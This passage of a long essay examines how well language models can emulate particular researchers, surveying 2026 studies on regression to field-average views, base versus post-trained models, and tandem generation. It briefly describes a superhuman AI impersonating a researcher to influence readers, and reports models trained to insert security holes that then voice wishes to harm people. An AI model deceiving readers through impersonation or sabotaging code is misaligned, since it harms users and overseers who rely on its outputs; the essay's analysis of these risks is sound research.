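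Wyeth answered that it may be hard to imitate a person faithfully for 1,000 years. The model would have to go far beyond its training data, and it isn't clear what a faithful imitation would do, since no human has lived that long. He thought running copies for shorter periods on many problems at once would still be powerful, but perhaps less capable than other methods.

At 100 times normal speed, the decision theorist's emulation would do more than eight years of thinking in a month and 1,000 years in ten. There is a fact about what she would have become after eight years, although nobody can observe it in time to check the emulation. After 1,000 years there may be no such fact, in which case calling the emulation's output faithful or unfaithful would mean little. This gives builders a reason to prefer many short runs to one very long one, even if their learning method works perfectly.

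### Asking for a blog post from 2050

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, earlier raised a different problem with using imitated researchers. He distinguishes simulating a researcher from predicting a researcher's output. An ideal simulation would be an uploaded mind working for a long time in a stable environment suited to research. People usually have in mind a model trained to predict text, which they might ask for a post that Wentworth will publish in 2050.

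A predicted post is useful only if it contains something nobody has worked out yet, so the model has to go well beyond the writing it trained on. Wentworth jokes that he might turn into an old researcher who repeats himself for decades, in which case his posts would be easy to predict but there would be no reason to predict them.

A model can also generalize too well. If it correctly concludes that AI will take over the world before 2050, the most accurate prediction of a text under Wentworth's name might be one written by a superhuman AI pretending to be him. Such an AI would presumably write to influence the reader. Wentworth says nobody knows how much room there is between generalizing enough and generalizing too much, or whether there is enough to be useful. Asking for a post from the near future is safer but yields less.

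A simulated researcher doesn't have this problem because its builders can choose an environment in which AI never takes over. A prompt can't set the environment this way. It only supplies the beginning of a document, from which the model infers what kind of world would have produced it. According to Wentworth, moving the researcher to a different world would require changing the model's internals, which researchers had so far managed only for much simpler things.

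He calculates that if humanity has a 1-in-32 chance of surviving advanced AI, selecting the worlds in which it survives takes log₂(32) = 5 bits. If the chance is about one in a million, it takes 20 bits, and even a successful selection of safe worlds may not give the desired result, because most of the surviving worlds could be ones in which an asteroid or a nuclear war stopped AI development, and few would contain Wentworth writing blog posts.

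One commenter suggested describing an unlikely but believable world, such as one where unusual weather on election days leads to the election of politicians who regulate AI strictly, but noted that the model might find the weather suspicious and infer that an AI was controlling it. Another commenter proposed having the simulated researcher relive the same day repeatedly with notes from previous rounds, which would keep the date from moving far into the future.

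Wentworth still called imitating researchers the best of the "Dumb Alignment Ideas". If human-level AI were to arrive the next month and nobody could delay it, he would have people ask for alignment research dated in the future, starting with dates not far ahead and reading each result carefully before continuing.

### The mathematics of 2026 as a test

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI announced 377 mathematical results, including a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the most famous open problem about prime numbers. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), mathematicians had long expected a proof to need new concepts, but it needed only unnoticed connections between old ones. This is a serious problem for Byrnes's starting point, because even experts can't reliably tell which problems need new concepts. It doesn't affect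 his prediction about linear algebra, since the old concepts were presumably in the model's training data.

Researchers disagree about how original the AI results are. The Algorithmic Bridge quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI saying that the company's model "isn't building new branches of mathematics". Earlier in the year, an OpenAI model had used algebraic number theory to disprove a conjecture by Paul Erdős on a simple geometric question, how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. In Physics World, the number theorist Arul Shankar credits AI models with "original ingenious ideas" because of that proof. Both views can be right, because an ingenious use of existing theory needn't create a new field.

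The proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced on November 20, is harder to classify. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account, in which he brought the pair close to combining two ideas that already worked in a simplified setting and guided the work to the right general case. Claude then supplied dozens of surprising steps. One used theta lifts, an established method for turning one highly symmetric function into another. Claude proposed chaining about √X of them to study the primes up to X, which means about a thousand for primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this use of the method to astonish other mathematicians.

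The proof is also too big for any model to hold in its context. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, counts 175,187 files and about 17 million lines in the version first released. At ten tokens a line, that is 170 times what a million-token context window can hold. So Claude could contribute to a body of connected results that it could never read all at once. This is evidence against any general claim that models can't build on large bodies of new material outside their weights.

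Byrnes has a partial answer. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which software checks every step, so the project could rely on a finished part without anyone understanding it. When a commenter in March cited an earlier system of this kind, Byrnes replied that people did mathematics long before proof-checking software existed. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying of the result that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Such a proof would not be enough for the decision theorist's colleagues, because they want to know how a month spent on weak teachers would change her view of the next problem, which they can't learn from a proof checker.

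These results settle much of the argument about capability on new problems, because they show that models can now produce major research on questions nobody had answered. The results are much weaker evidence about fidelity on new problems, because Claude was working as itself and had not been asked to think like Alpöge. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions of the argument ran to more than 250,000 pages, which no mathematician would produce alone. Alpöge says that the proof uses far more mathematics than he imagined as a student, and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

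Suppose someone had built an emulation of Alpöge a month earlier, and it had proposed the chain of √X theta lifts. The answer would have been brilliant, but his amazement suggests he wouldn't have given it at the time. He might have reached it with longer to think, though, since he also remarks of the length √X, "what else could it be?" The proposal could therefore have matched the answer he would have given after more thought, but not the one he would have given then. Knowing that the proposal was correct wouldn't have let anyone determine which of the two it matched.

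The same proof is a mild example of Wentworth's problem. If someone in 2024 had asked a model to predict Alpöge's most important work of November 2026, a perfect prediction would have included the ideas that came from Claude. The example is mild because no AI had taken over the world or set out to deceive anyone. A prompt for the decision theorist's memo of 2030 would have the same flaw, because by then she will probably be working with AI too. Her colleagues would do better to leave out the date and ask what she would write after a month with the papers and her two critics, without help from an AI.

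## Falling back on the field's average view

If her colleagues ask the emulation that question, they may get a competent, well-informed memo that any good machine learning researcher could have written. A weak model might write such a memo because it can't reproduce her way of thinking. A strong model might write it too, because when the evidence about a person runs out, the safest guess is that she thinks what people in her position usually think. For a researcher, this is the field average, the answer typical of researchers in the field, which a model can give without any information about her.

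### Why the best guess is close to the average

Suppose researchers rate research directions from 0 (worthless) to 100 (essential), and the field's average rating of a new direction is 60. The decision theorist's ratings are 30 points below the field's on the topics she has written about. How far below 60 should a predictor expect her rating of the new direction to be?

Let x be a researcher's departure from the field average on the known topics, and y the same researcher's departure on the new topic. A simple predictor guesses that y = bx, and the best b is the one with the smallest average squared error across researchers. Since departures average out to zero, that error is

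Var(y) − 2b × Cov(x, y) + b² × Var(x)

Here the variance, Var, measures how widely researchers differ on a topic, and the covariance, Cov, measures how far the two departures go together. The error is smallest when b = Cov(x, y) ÷ Var(x). If researchers differ equally widely on the old and new topics, this is simply the correlation r between the departures, which lies between −1 and 1:

best guess of the departure on the new topic = r × departure on the known topics

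If the new topic is closely related to the old ones, with a correlation of 0.8, the best guess is 24 points below the average, or 36. If the correlation is 0.1, the best guess is 3 points below, or 57.

On average, 57 is the best guess, but it is a very poor guide to her own rating. If researchers' ratings follow a bell curve around the field average with a standard deviation of 20 points, hers will fall within five points of 57 only about one time in five. If a builder made the same calculation for a hundred researchers, the guesses would have a standard deviation of 2 points instead of 20, and the researchers would seem to agree much more than they do.

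More of the researcher's writing helps only to a limited extent if it covers loosely related topics. Suppose she has written on forty topics, and her departures from the field's average view on them have a correlation of 0.1 with each other and with her departure on the new topic. The average of all forty departures then has a correlation of 0.29 with the new one, and adding more topics of this kind could not raise it above 0.32. A single closely related topic, with a correlation above 0.32, would predict her departure better than any number of these.

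### How much of a person the models recover

In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) measured how far language models fall back on the average answer when they predict particular people's survey answers. They used four public datasets. Two come from the same pool of Americans, who had answered more than 500 questions about themselves. The other two are a collection of 210 social science experiments and a survey about the 2016 American election.

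Ahn and colleagues first split every answer into the item mean, which is the average human answer to that question, and the person's departure from it. In one dataset, Twin-2K-500, people had answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, which let the researchers separate the stable part of each departure from noise. They then divided the stable part into a person signal, which is someone's tendency to answer higher or lower than others across all questions, and a person-by-item signal, which is what remains on the particular question. Someone who likes jazz more than most people do and cilantro less has a person-by-item signal on both.

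| Part of the departure | Share of the variance in departures | How much of it the model recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Person signal | 6.4% | About a third |
| Person-by-item signal | 54.8% | About a tenth |
| Noise | 38.8% | None (nothing can predict it) |

So 61.2% of the variance in departures was stable, and a perfect predictor could have explained all of that. The model explained 5.3%, with a range of 1.8% to 10.8% across the four datasets. This small share was not due to chance. When Ahn and colleagues randomly reassigned one dataset's predictions to other participants, the share explained fell from 4.4% to 0.04% or less in each of 10,000 attempts.

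These shares also suggest that the correlation of 0.1 in the worked example is realistic, at least for surveys. If the person signal is 6.4 points out of 61.2, then a person's stable departures on two random questions have an average correlation of about 0.1. Closely related questions can have a much higher correlation.

Ahn and colleagues then compared the models with a predictor that always gives the average answer of the other participants and uses no information about the person being predicted. It scored higher than the models in all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points on a scale of 100. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, which were not given anyone's answers to the question and could only estimate the average. In one dataset, their estimates were off by 8.6 points on average.

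A model can score high on the ratio of its agreement with a person to the person's agreement with themselves without capturing what distinguishes that person. On Twin-2K-500, the model scored 89.0% on a ratio of this kind, less than the 92.6% scored by always giving the average.

Ahn and colleagues tested whether the models simply lacked information by running an ordinary statistical regression on the same personal records. The regression explained 15.4% of the variance in departures from the average, compared with 5.3% for the language model. It had an advantage, since it could learn from other participants how the records relate to each question. Even so, the records contained more about these people than the language model used, so the model stayed closer to the average than the evidence required.

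In the other dataset drawn from the same pool of Americans, fuller descriptions of the person raised the share explained from 0.1% with no description to 2.2% with demographic details and 4.4% with the full record. Switching to other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not raise it further, though none of the models tested is among the strongest of late 2026.

Fine-tuning on human answers made the model worse at matching individuals. The person-by-item signal it recovered fell from 4.3% to 1.7% of the variance in one dataset and from 5.7% to 0.5% in another. In the first dataset, the fine-tuned model's answers varied almost as much as people's did, so they looked more lifelike even though they fit the individuals less well.

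The result closest to a test on unseen problems comes from the experiments dataset. A model fine-tuned on 170 of the studies explained 7.6% of the variance in people's departures from the average on those studies, but only 0.7% on 40 new ones. An ordinary model without this fine-tuning explained 1.8% on the same 40. Testing the fine-tuned model only on familiar studies would have made it seem much better at telling people apart than it was on new ones.

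### Being right about people and wrong about a person

A model can reproduce an average effect without predicting which people differ from it. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, reconstructed 12 classic psychology experiments from Twin-2K-500. One tested the framing effect, in which different descriptions of the same outcomes lead people to choose differently. The effect was 0.76 standard deviations in the human participants and 0.94 in their digital twins, which most researchers would count as a successful replication. But among people who had read the same description, the correlation between a person's answer and their twin's was 0.003.

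The median correlation across the experiments was 0.028. The highest was 0.26, in an experiment where the twins got the direction of the average effect wrong. Wang and colleagues then tried a case that should have suited the models better, predicting how Democrats and Republicans view each other from profiles that included party membership. The best model's average correlation was still only 0.22. Newer models usually came closer to the human averages but were not always better at telling individuals apart.

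The cases that matter most for an emulated researcher are those where the person disagrees with everyone else. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 32 trained annotators, who compared pairs of chatbot replies and chose either the one they preferred or neutral. A language model then read one to eight of an annotator's earlier judgments, sometimes with the annotator's spoken reasons, and predicted that person's new judgments.

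Annotators departed from the consensus on a little over a fifth of the pairs. On those pairs, the model gave the annotator's exact answer 36% to 37% of the time. Picking one of the three answers at random would score 33%, so I don't think this is much of an achievement, even though, as He and colleagues point out, a predictor that follows the consensus would score zero there. Over all pairs, the model also had no statistically significant advantage over always predicting the annotator's most common answer.

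An annotator's own examples predicted their judgments better than someone else's examples did, by 2.8 percentage points for the harmlessness of replies and 4.4 for their helpfulness. The annotators who disagreed with others most were also the hardest to predict. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to emulate a researcher, because people usually want to emulate someone whose opinions differ from those of their colleagues.

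### From survey answers to research judgments

The same split applies to the decision theorist's verdicts on research proposals. Her person signal might be that she is harsher than her colleagues about nearly everything, which an emulation could learn from a few dozen reviews. Her person-by-item signal is that she defends one proposal everyone else dismisses, and rejects a fashionable one because it confuses two kinds of uncertainty. Her colleagues built the emulation for judgments of this second kind, but in surveys the models recovered only a tenth of the equivalent signal.

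Some evidence on experts looks more encouraging. In *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) had 27 specialists score about 300 product ideas on qualities such as technical validity and market size. The specialists often disagreed about exact scores. Models given a specialist's own earlier scores mostly matched that specialist's scoring more closely than models given other people's scores.

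But the specialists differed a lot in how strict they were, and a model can learn strictness from a handful of scores. So part of the gain may be person signal, which is the easier part to recover. Hirota and colleagues also discarded predictions in which the model reported low confidence, and the new ideas were the same kind as the earlier ones and scored on the same qualities. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) found that models could predict a particular finance chief's optimism better with more information, including that person's past answers. But the same survey had asked about that optimism before, and a model has no earlier answer to use on a problem the decision theorist has never worked on.

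The largest test on scientists, reported in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), was less encouraging. More than 5,000 researchers rated hypotheses that language models had generated from puzzles in the researchers' own papers. Other models then tried to predict the ratings, sometimes while role-playing the scientist based on the scientist's own ideas. No model's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on novelty, feasibility, probability of being true or willingness to pursue the idea. Role-playing helped in most settings, but made the novelty ratings less accurate.

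The models rated almost every hypothesis as fairly good, while the scientists gave weak ones low scores. Asking the models to use extreme scores barely changed this. So a model that falls back on "the average" may be using its own standard for an acceptable rating, which can be more lenient than the field's. An emulation of a severe critic could then be milder than the critic's ordinary colleagues. Post-training may narrow the range of answers further.

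Survey findings only partly carry over to research. A research problem has no fixed response scale, and the researcher may spend a month deciding what the question is. The field's average view is also harder to identify. A decision theorist writing about neural networks belongs to two fields, and her emulation could fall back on what either decision theorists or machine learning researchers usually say. The resulting memos would look very different, but neither would express her view.

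On the other hand, a researcher's writings are better evidence, page for page, than a survey record. A respondent's record might show that she dislikes risk and votes for a certain party. The decision theorist's forty papers give her reasons, and a reason can apply to a case its author never considered. If she has argued for twenty years that a guarantee is worthless unless it holds against an opponent who knows the method, an emulation can apply the same test to a method for weak teachers. A study by He and colleagues found that adding annotators' spoken reasons improved prediction more than any other addition, though by only a few percentage points.

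I therefore expect emulations of researchers to recover more than a tenth of the signal, at least where the researcher's arguments bear directly on the new problem. The survey data are consistent with this. On ten questions about people's support for particular policies, the model recovered about a quarter of the person-by-item signal. On the other questions it recovered less than a hundredth, although people's stable differences there were nearly as large. How much an emulation of the decision theorist recovers probably depends on how many of her arguments apply to weak teachers, and the number of pages she has written is a poor guide to that.

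### Open questions that sound half-answered

Models can also make new research sound familiar when people ask about it. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) took 40 research questions from papers that a conference had just accepted, all published after the models' training, and hid those papers from the models' searches. When asked for a plain yes or no, OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra correctly judged 98% of the questions to be unstudied. In its ordinary answers to a researcher, it clearly said so for only 8%.

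The other answers were mostly hedged. One question was whether a model can use a handful of someone's past decisions to predict which personal information they will share in conversation. GPT-6-Sol, another OpenAI model, answered, "Yes—substantially, though your exact setting may still be open." When asked separately, it judged the question unstudied. The paper it cited had tested other privacy settings and used a much longer history of each person.

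All six leading systems that Zyskind tested had a gap of this kind, from 30 to 90 percentage points. In a wider comparison of 22 models, the more capable ones judged more accurately but had larger gaps. The main cause seems to be the most closely related paper. When Zyskind replaced it with one that only shared the topic, the share of hedged answers fell from 61% to 33%. Even when the models weren't given the paper, they hedged more often if they could recall it.

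The predictor in the worked example regresses to the average because it lacks evidence, but these models give a misleading answer even though they have the right judgment available. Correcting that answer therefore doesn't require learning more about the researcher. Zyskind built a new answer from the model's separate judgment and its checks of the cited papers, which raised Astra's share of clear answers from 8% to 95%.

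None of these models was emulating anybody, most of the questions came from machine learning, and other AI models graded the answers. The same habit could still affect the memo on weak teachers. Suppose the emulation has an idea that follows from the decision theorist's work on prediction, and the closest published method shares half its vocabulary. If the emulation presents the idea as a variant of that method, her colleagues may set it aside as already done and lose the part that came from her. They could ask in a fresh session what the published method leaves unanswered.

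### Is the average a better answer anyway?

Someone who only wants to know how to train a strong model with a weak teacher might not mind this. Individual researchers have blind spots, and averaging over many people cancels some of their errors. If the emulation falls back on the field's view where it has little information about her, its memo may be more accurate than the one she would have written.

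An emulated researcher may well fall back on the field's average view. *Prompting for Policy* (2025) had a language model play more than 2,000 different characters in the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters. The model's forecasts were about as accurate as the human experts', but the characters agreed with each other far more than the experts did. The forecasts were about as good without the character descriptions.

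Likewise, if the most accurate memo from the emulated decision theorist is the one the field would write, her colleagues should ask a generic model for it. The emulation then adds only her name, which makes the memo worse in one respect, because readers will trust it as much as they trust her record. The mistake is bigger if they consult several emulations. Ten emulated researchers who all fall back on the field's average view will appear to have reached the same conclusion independently, even though their answers all come from the same model's estimate of that average.

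Her disagreements with the field can also be valuable, even if she is wrong more often than the field is. Suppose she disagrees with most of her colleagues on 30 out of 100 proposals, and the majority turns out to be right about 20 of them. On the other ten, she catches mistakes that most of her colleagues missed, and a research group can check her objections before acting on them. An emulation that sided with the majority on all 30 would be right more often than she is but much less useful as a critic.

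A fair test of an emulation should therefore compare it with the field average. In the earlier example, the emulation agreed with the decision theorist on 68 of 100 proposals, while she agreed with herself on 80. If the majority of her field agrees with her on 70, the emulation predicted her answers slightly less well than a poll of her field would. Its 68 matches might include 9 of the 30 proposals on which she disagrees with the majority. The emulation would then have disagreed with the majority on 20 proposals and matched her on 9 of them. If it had chosen those 20 at random, it would have matched her on about 6. The emulation may have captured some of her individual judgment, but with only 100 proposals the difference could easily be luck.

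Memos can't be averaged, so the natural baseline for longer work is a memo from the same model without her writings in the prompt. Her colleagues could also replace her writings with another decision theorist's papers and ask for the memo again. If all three memos recommend much the same thing for much the same reasons, her forty papers have contributed very little. Tests on researchers' own later papers need these comparisons too, because a model that can predict where a field is heading can also predict some of what any of its members will write next.

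## Base models and post-trained models as emulators

Before asking for a memo, the decision theorist's colleagues have to choose a model to write it. Builders mostly use post-trained models, such as GPT-5.1 in DeepConnect or the Gemini model in the Kiriluk system, because these follow instructions and are easy to buy. Developers post-train models to make them better assistants, but a good deal of evidence suggests that this also makes them worse at imitating people.

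### One character out of many

One explanation is the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, in which post-training refines one of a base model's many characters, the Assistant. Each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. When researchers trained models to slip security holes into code, the models also began to express a wish to harm people, as if the training had shown that the Assistant was malicious. This didn't happen when the training prompts openly asked for insecure code, since writing it on request isn't evidence of malice.

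On this account, the other characters are still in the model after post-training. Marks and colleagues cite a comparison in which under 1% of a post-trained model's internal features were new. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that emotional content is as easy to detect in the internal activity of base models as in post-trained models. So post-training probably doesn't erase whatever the base model learned about the decision theorist.

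But the Assistant can influence text that isn't in its own voice. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin. If it landed heads, the model would get a harmless probability problem, and if it landed tails, the model would have to help poison a city's water supply. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many versions of this test, its base model typically gave each side about 50%. A memo in the decision theorist's voice could similarly lean towards conclusions the Assistant prefers, and this would be much harder to notice than a biased coin.

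Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, suggest that a post-trained model may emulate a person by having the Assistant pretend to be them. They also mention a simpler possibility, that post-training just makes answers less varied and no inner character is involved. Nobody has yet established which is right.

Some narrowing follows from a standard method of post-training, in which developers reward replies that people rate highly but penalise the model for moving too far from the base model. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, give the formula for the ideal result:

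new probability of a reply ∝ base probability × e^(reward ÷ β)

Here β sets how strongly the training keeps the model close to its starting point. Suppose a base model that has read the decision theorist's papers gives a 60% chance to a blunt rejection of some proposal and 40% to a balanced assessment, and raters' preferences score the balanced reply one point higher. With β at 0.5, the odds of the balanced reply rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and the chance of the blunt reply falls to 17%. With β at 0.25, that chance falls to 3%. If she would have rejected the proposal bluntly six times out of ten, the trained model now does so much less often than she would.

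Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, measured the narrowing directly. They asked GPT-4o 200 times to answer A with a probability of 70% and B with 30%, and it answered A every time. When they asked it to describe the distribution instead, it got the percentages right. They also followed an open model, OLMo-2, through its post-training and measured the total variation distance between its answers and the requested distributions, which is the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The distance was 0.236 before post-training, and 0.321, 0.411 and 0.442 after each of three stages. Further training on ordinary text and code didn't have this effect on another model, Qwen2.5.

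Jang and colleagues also gave GPT-4o descriptions of people and asked each imagined person the same opinion question 50 times. In 57% of cases, all 50 answers were the same. This is a serious fault in a simulated survey, because people who share a description often disagree. It matters less when emulating one researcher, who may well give the same verdict most of the time, but the model's repeated answer still has to match hers.

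### Which models predict people better

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison. Its dataset, Psych-201, contains about 26 million responses by 208,021 participants in psychology experiments. Each transcript covers a whole session, such as a list of real and invented words with the key the participant pressed for each. The researchers measured how much probability a model gave to the participants' responses.

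Base models predicted people better than their post-trained versions did in almost every comparison, across three model families. The average gap was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained to reason, both small. But in the Qwen family, the gap for instruction-following models grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models kept improving. The post-trained models were also less accurate, which narrower answers alone can't explain, because a model that had only become more certain would still have picked the likeliest human response as often as before.

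Binz and colleagues also added each participant's age, gender, nationality, education, diagnoses and questionnaire results to the prompt. This changed the predictions by at most 0.02 standard deviations, for base and post-trained models alike. The base models were therefore better at predicting people in general, which wouldn't by itself make an emulation more like the decision theorist. The test may understate how much a description can affect predictions, because the transcripts already contained the participant's earlier responses.

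Post-training doesn't have to make models less human-like. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on an earlier version of the dataset, predicted people's behavior in new kinds of experiments 0.28 standard deviations better than it did before fine-tuning. The goal of further training seems to matter more than whether a model is trained further.

Shapira and colleagues found a more lopsided result, but only in some situations. They had 120 pairs of base and post-trained models predict 10,050 decisions people made in repeated games, in which players bargained over money, decided whether to trust a seller, negotiated a price or chose whether to cooperate. The base model's predictions correlated better with people's decisions in 213 comparisons, and the post-trained model's did in 22. Telling the models to predict what a human would do didn't help the post-trained ones.

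The result reversed when people played a game only once, with post-trained models winning 57 comparisons to 14. Post-trained models also won 62 to 28 at predicting choices between simple lotteries. The same reversal occurred within the bargaining game, where post-trained models won 61 to 32 in the first round and base models won 82 to 4 from the second round on.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training teaches models how people should act, which is often a good guide to what people do until they have a history with each other and start to retaliate, return favours and protect their reputations. In the one-shot games, the post-trained models' predictions were closer to the Nash equilibrium, the textbook solution in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

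The decision theorist's work might follow a similar pattern. Her verdict on a clean puzzle may be close to what the theory recommends, and a post-trained model may predict it well. By her third week on the problem of weak teachers, her next step depends on what has failed and how attached she is to her own idea. A post-trained emulation might then do what a sensible researcher should do, even though she would have persisted for another week. This is only an analogy, since nobody has run such a test on research, and haggling over money is very different from working on a proof.

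The effect of post-training also depends on how much people disagree about a question. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combined 20 datasets of multiple-choice questions and had models predict how groups of people had answered. A score of 100 means a perfect prediction, and 0 means doing no better than giving every option the same share. In 13 pairs of models, post-training raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew, and post-training lowered the score once entropy passed about 0.8, on a scale where 0 means everyone gives the same answer and 1 means an even split. For a yes-or-no question, an entropy of 0.8 is roughly a 76 to 24 split.

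This is a problem for emulated researchers, because people want them mainly for divisive questions. But averaged over all questions, post-training helped models with more than ten billion parameters. Hu and colleagues attribute a gain of 6.46 points to its direct effect, probably better instruction-following, and a loss of 1.74 points to narrower answers. The comparison is imperfect because the post-trained models stated the percentages they expected, while the researchers read the base models' predictions from their next-word probabilities.

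### Speaking as a person or estimating what they would say

A model can answer as one person at a time, so that a distribution emerges from many answers, or it can directly estimate what share of people would give each answer. Grief-Albert and colleagues argue that these are different tasks, and that studies of simulated opinion seem to conflict partly because they don't separate the two. They tested both tasks on 59 survey questions about economics, with three pairs of models. The table gives the average total variation distance from the real answers, so lower is better.

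| Model pair | Base, speaking as people | Post-trained, speaking as people | Base, estimating | Post-trained, estimating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

Base models were clearly better at speaking as people, and post-trained models were usually better at estimating. Giving every option an equal share would have scored 0.271, so the base models' advantage in speaking partly reflects how badly the post-trained models did. In two of the three pairs, the post-trained model's estimate was more accurate than anything the base model produced. Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers tested only on estimating, did best at 0.142. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that post-trained models generally know real-world distributions at least as well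 as base models do.

Post-trained models can still seem better at emulating people because they respond more strongly to a description of the person. When Grief-Albert and colleagues asked models to speak as members of groups such as Democrats and Republicans, post-trained models made the groups differ about twice as much as they really do, while base models showed about 70% of the real difference. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, similarly found that the post-trained version of a model always reacted more to personas, and that choosing it could make the match with real people worse. Adjusting the temperature fixed most of this problem, but not mistakes about how the groups compare with each other. A memo that works the decision theorist's favourite idea into every paragraph may therefore seem very like her to her colleagues,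 even though it is a caricature.

If they only want to know whether she would support a proposal, they could ask a strong post-trained model in the third person how likely she is to support it, and why. This might avoid the problem of the Assistant playing a part, and it gives a number they can check against her real verdicts. The survey results support this only indirectly, because estimating how a population divides is easier than predicting one person. An estimate also can't replace the memo, because the research is thinking of the conclusion, and someone has to do that before anyone can ask how likely she is to reach it.

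### What base models do badly

A month of work on weak teachers means reading papers, running experiments and keeping to a plan. Base models are hard to use for any of this because they continue an instruction like any other text. Shapira and colleagues got usable predictions from base models only when the prompt ended in a half-finished line of structured data. With looser endings, the total probability the models assigned to valid answers fell from about 90% to below 10%.

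*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) describes a similar problem with tools, the programs an agent calls to search or run code. Two small Gemma 3 base models named the right tool for a request only 2% and 3% of the time, although researchers could identify it from the models' internal activity 69% and 75% of the time. Larger base models may do better, but an agent has to call tools hundreds of times.

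Further training can fix much of this. *Training LLMs with Reinforcement Learning for Intent-Aware Personalized Question Answering* (2026) trained both kinds of model to tailor answers to particular users, and afterwards the post-trained models led by only about 2% on average. But that training is itself post-training, so anyone who builds an emulation this way would have to check that it doesn't narrow the model's answers again.

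Reasoning is a harder problem. Marks and colleagues point out that a base model that can write excellent code may still write mediocre code, because mediocre code is often the more likely continuation. Similarly, a base model that continues the decision theorist's notes may produce a digression, a wrong step or a list of references, since all of these are common in notes. Post-training makes a model use its ability more reliably. It may also add new ability, though researchers disagree about how much.

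This can reduce fidelity. Reasoning was one of the two areas of Psych-201 in which post-training did the most harm, and Binz and colleagues suggest that training for correct answers overwrites human shortcuts and biases. An emulation of the decision theorist could lose her slips, her blind spots and, with them, some of her best objections.

Grief-Albert et al. note that developers don't release the base versions of frontier models, so nobody outside these companies can check whether the pattern holds for the strongest models. In practice, the colleagues would therefore be choosing between an open base model and a much more capable post-trained one. The base model may imitate people in general better and still write a worse memo because it can't follow the machine learning.

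### Letting one model write and another choose

In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) try to combine the strengths of base and post-trained models to simulate people in conversation. In one example, a traveller had a private list of wishes for a trip, including outdoor seating. When the other speaker asked how things were going, the real traveller's reply was only that all was well, and so was a base model's. A post-trained model's reply was that it was good, followed immediately by a request for places with outdoor seating.

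Their tandem model works as follows:

1. The base model receives the conversation as plain text, without instructions, ending with the name of the person who speaks next.
2. It writes several candidate replies.
3. A post-trained model reads the conversation and the candidates. In one version, it first plans what the person would want from the reply and then scores the candidates. In the other, it goes through them in order and takes the first one that meets every criterion on a list.
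4. It returns the chosen candidate word for word, because rewriting it would bring back the assistant's style.

The larger base models scored 0.95 to 0.97 on a measure of how closely generated replies resemble human ones, where 1 means indistinguishable. The tandem model scored almost the same, while post-trained models working alone did substantially worse. The tandem model also came closest to matching the order in which people make requests, give information and confirm details. Its replies were nearly as varied as the base model's.

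All these tests used single turns of conversation, and a research memo is much longer. If a memo has 40 paragraphs and the base model writes an acceptable next paragraph 90% of the time, the chance that a whole draft is acceptable is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%. The post-trained model would have to read about 68 drafts, on average, to find an acceptable one. Having it choose paragraph by paragraph makes more sense.

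But this can let the post-trained model largely decide where the argument goes, even though the base model writes every sentence. If the post-trained model picks the best of eight candidates each time, it chooses among 8⁴⁰ (about 10³⁶) possible memos. Taking the first acceptable candidate is safer for fidelity, because it removes only the one paragraph in ten that has a defect and otherwise leaves the base model's mix of ideas unchanged.

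That only works if the criteria are limited to real defects, such as a false calculation or a paragraph that strays from the subject. If they include how convincing an argument is, the result will again reflect the post-trained model's taste. Even a rule against contradictions can remove realistic text. In *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans*, Moon, Kang and colleagues (2026) used a post-trained model to filter out inconsistent answers from a base model, and they warn that such filters need care because real people are often inconsistent. The decision theorist, for example, may contradict something she wrote nine pages earlier because she has changed her mind.

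Choosing among candidates also can't supply an idea that none of them contains. If the crucial step appears in one out of 1,000 continuations, a set of eight candidates will include it less than 1% of the time. Since the post-trained model isn't allowed to edit, it has to either throw away an otherwise excellent paragraph with one wrong sign or keep the mistake. Kang and colleagues' prompt for the second version also doesn't let it reject every candidate. That is reasonable in small talk, but in research, such as when writing a proof, the model should be able to ask for more candidates or stop.

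### Dividing the work

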